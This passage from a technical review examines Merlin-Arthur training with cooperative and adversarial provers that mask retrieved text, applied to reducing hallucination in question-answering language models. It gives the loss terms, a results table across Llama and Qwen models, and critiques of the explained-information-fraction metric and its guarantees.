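| 20% | 98.1% | 98.8% | 97.0% | 97.7% |

Turan and colleagues write that their method had the highest test accuracy in every setting. It did not with three classes and no clean images, although the difference is smaller than the variation between runs. This is consistent with the fact that Morgana can exploit a feature only if it also occurs in another class. Just 105 clean images gave her some counterexamples, and the method's accuracy with three classes rose by almost three points, while the nonlinear model's did not improve.

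An auditor whose test data contain the same shortcut could not expose it either, and Turan and colleagues say that their guarantee is not causal.

### Answers from retrieved documents

Many language models answer questions using documents that a search program retrieves, but they may ignore the documents and answer from memory, or make something up. *Bounding Hallucinations* (Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues, 2026) trained such models to play Arthur, with a Merlin and a Morgana who each hide 60% of the retrieved text. Arthur should answer if the remaining text supports an answer and write "Reject" otherwise.

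Suppose the text has five sentences. The program hides one sentence at a time and records how likely Arthur is to give the correct answer, to reject, or to say something else. Merlin then hides the three sentences that, when hidden alone, left the correct answer most likely. Morgana hides the three that, when hidden alone, made a wrong answer most likely. The hidden words keep their places in the text, but the network can't use them. The same procedure works with single tokens instead of sentences.

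Testing one sentence at a time is fast but can fail badly when the text is repetitive. If two sentences both contain the answer, removing either one changes little. Morgana then has no reason to hide them, although hiding both would remove the evidence, and Merlin may hide both because each looks dispensable. Morgana would find more ways to fool Arthur by trying every combination, but even a text of 20 sentences has 125,970 ways to hide twelve. The true α is therefore hard to know, even though both provers use the same method.

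This Morgana also never adds anything to the text, so the experiments do not show how Arthur would treat a forged or mistaken document. Deiseroth and colleagues warn that their system would accept misinformation in its sources as proof.

Arthur's training minimises the sum of three losses:

- with the full text, −ln p(correct answer), weighted 0.25;
- with Merlin's text, −ln p(correct answer), weighted 0.5;
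- with Morgana's text, the average of −ln p(correct answer) and −ln p("Reject"), weighted 0.25.

Deiseroth and colleagues included both rejection and the correct answer in the last loss so that Arthur would not reject whenever some text was missing. But that loss is smallest when he gives each response a probability of one half, even if Morgana has removed all the evidence. If he instead rejects with 99% probability and gives the correct answer with 1%, his loss is 2.3, compared with 0.69 for the even split. Without evidence he can only know the correct answer from memory, so this loss partly works against the purpose of the training. The original Merlin-Arthur classifier avoids the problem because its loss depends only on the sum of the two probabilities.

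### The explained information fraction

To express the guarantee as a single number, Deiseroth and colleagues divide the guaranteed information by the information in the model's own predictions. With P for the guaranteed precision, C for the model's accuracy and H_b for the entropy of a yes-or-no question, the explained information fraction is

(1 − H_b(P)) / (1 − H_b(C)).

If both errors are 10% and κ/α is 1, the numerator is 0.28. An accuracy of 90% makes the denominator 0.53 and the fraction 0.52. With the same errors, an accuracy of 75% would make the fraction about 1.5, so a less accurate model can get a better score, and the fraction can exceed 1. The main results count only questions that Arthur answers correctly from the full text, which avoids this problem. C is then 1, and the fraction is 1 − H_b(P).

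The experiments used three models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. HotpotQA has questions that require combining several facts, SQuAD 2.0 has questions about single passages, including some that the passage does not answer, and TriviaQA has general-knowledge questions with noisier texts. Each cell gives the result of ordinary fine-tuning, then that of Merlin-Arthur training:

| Model | Data set | Accuracy, full text (%) | Completeness (%) | Soundness (%) | Explained fraction |
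|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | SQuAD | 74 / 72 | 99 / 99 | 84 / 96 | 0.34 / 0.62 |
| Llama 1B | HotpotQA | 80 / 83 | 98 / 90 | 26 / 90 | 0 / 0.31 |
| Llama 1B | TriviaQA | 59 / 57 | 99 / 99 | 91 / 91 | 0.03 / 0.29 |
| Llama 3B | SQuAD | 79 / 80 | 99 / 97 | 78 / 97 | 0.39 / 0.59 |
| Llama 3B | HotpotQA | 84 / 86 | 99 / 94 | 28 / 92 | 0 / 0.35 |
| Llama 3B | TriviaQA | 60 / 63 | 98 / 100 | 95 / 93 | 0.25 / 0.61 |
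| Qwen 4B | SQuAD | 81 / 80 | 99 / 95 | 84 / 98 | 0.45 / 0.58 |
| Qwen 4B | HotpotQA | 84 / 86 | 99 / 93 | 24 / 92 | 0 / 0.37 |
| Qwen 4B | TriviaQA | 62 / 62 | 98 / 100 | 92 / 85 | 0.17 / 0.55 |

Soundness improved greatly on HotpotQA, with little effect on accuracy. That data set has no unanswerable questions, so ordinary fine-tuning gives a model no examples of when to reject. Morgana supplies them without human labelling. When the team hid the whole text, the models answered from memory before training but tended to abstain afterwards. On TriviaQA, however, soundness did not improve for any of the three models.

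The published fractions are harder to interpret because they don't follow from the error rates reported beside them. For Llama 1B on TriviaQA, both kinds of training gave a completeness of 99% and a soundness of 91%, so the formula gives 0.55 for both, but the published values are 0.03 and 0.29. For Qwen on the same data, ordinary fine-tuning scores higher by the formula, 0.55 to 0.44, but far lower in the published values. Averaging over batches, or using the worse of two classes, might explain such differences.

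### How much of the guarantee survives?

Deiseroth and colleagues set both κ and α to about 1, arguing that strongly skewed features are unlikely in thousands of random samples and assuming that Morgana is at least as powerful as Merlin. Neither value comes from a measurement. At the error rates of Llama 1B on HotpotQA, a κ/α of 3 would remove about three quarters of the guaranteed information.

The fraction counts only questions that Arthur gets right, which excludes between 14% and 43% of the questions after Merlin-Arthur training. This was meant to separate bad explanations from bad predictions, but it also excludes questions where a model misreads the full text and invents an answer, so the fraction puts no limit on ordinary hallucinations of this kind. Arthur also gets help with longer answers. For each token after the first, he sees the correct beginning of the answer, so his own earlier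 mistakes can't mislead him as they could when he writes freely.

The theorem needs two classes, so Deiseroth and colleagues treat the correct answer as one class and all wrong answers as the other. But these are classes of Arthur's outputs, and the theorem is about classes of inputs. Every question has a correct response, even if that response is "Reject", so the true class is always "correct". A label that never changes carries 0 bits of information, not the 1 bit used in the formula. One could fix this by giving Arthur a set of proposed answers, half of them wrong, and asking him which are right. In the experiments he writes the answers himself, so the theorem does not convert his completeness and soundness into bits, though both are still useful test results.

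Independent replications are hard to find. The original classifier and the version with concepts came out of the same project, according to *Expanding Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, the project page of IOL, a research group in Berlin. Wäldchen, who wrote the hardness paper, was also a member of that project. Deiseroth and colleagues, most of whom work at the company Aleph Alpha, come closest to an outside test, though one of them also co-wrote the concept paper. They changed the task, the provers and the loss, and reused the bound without checking it against measured precision.
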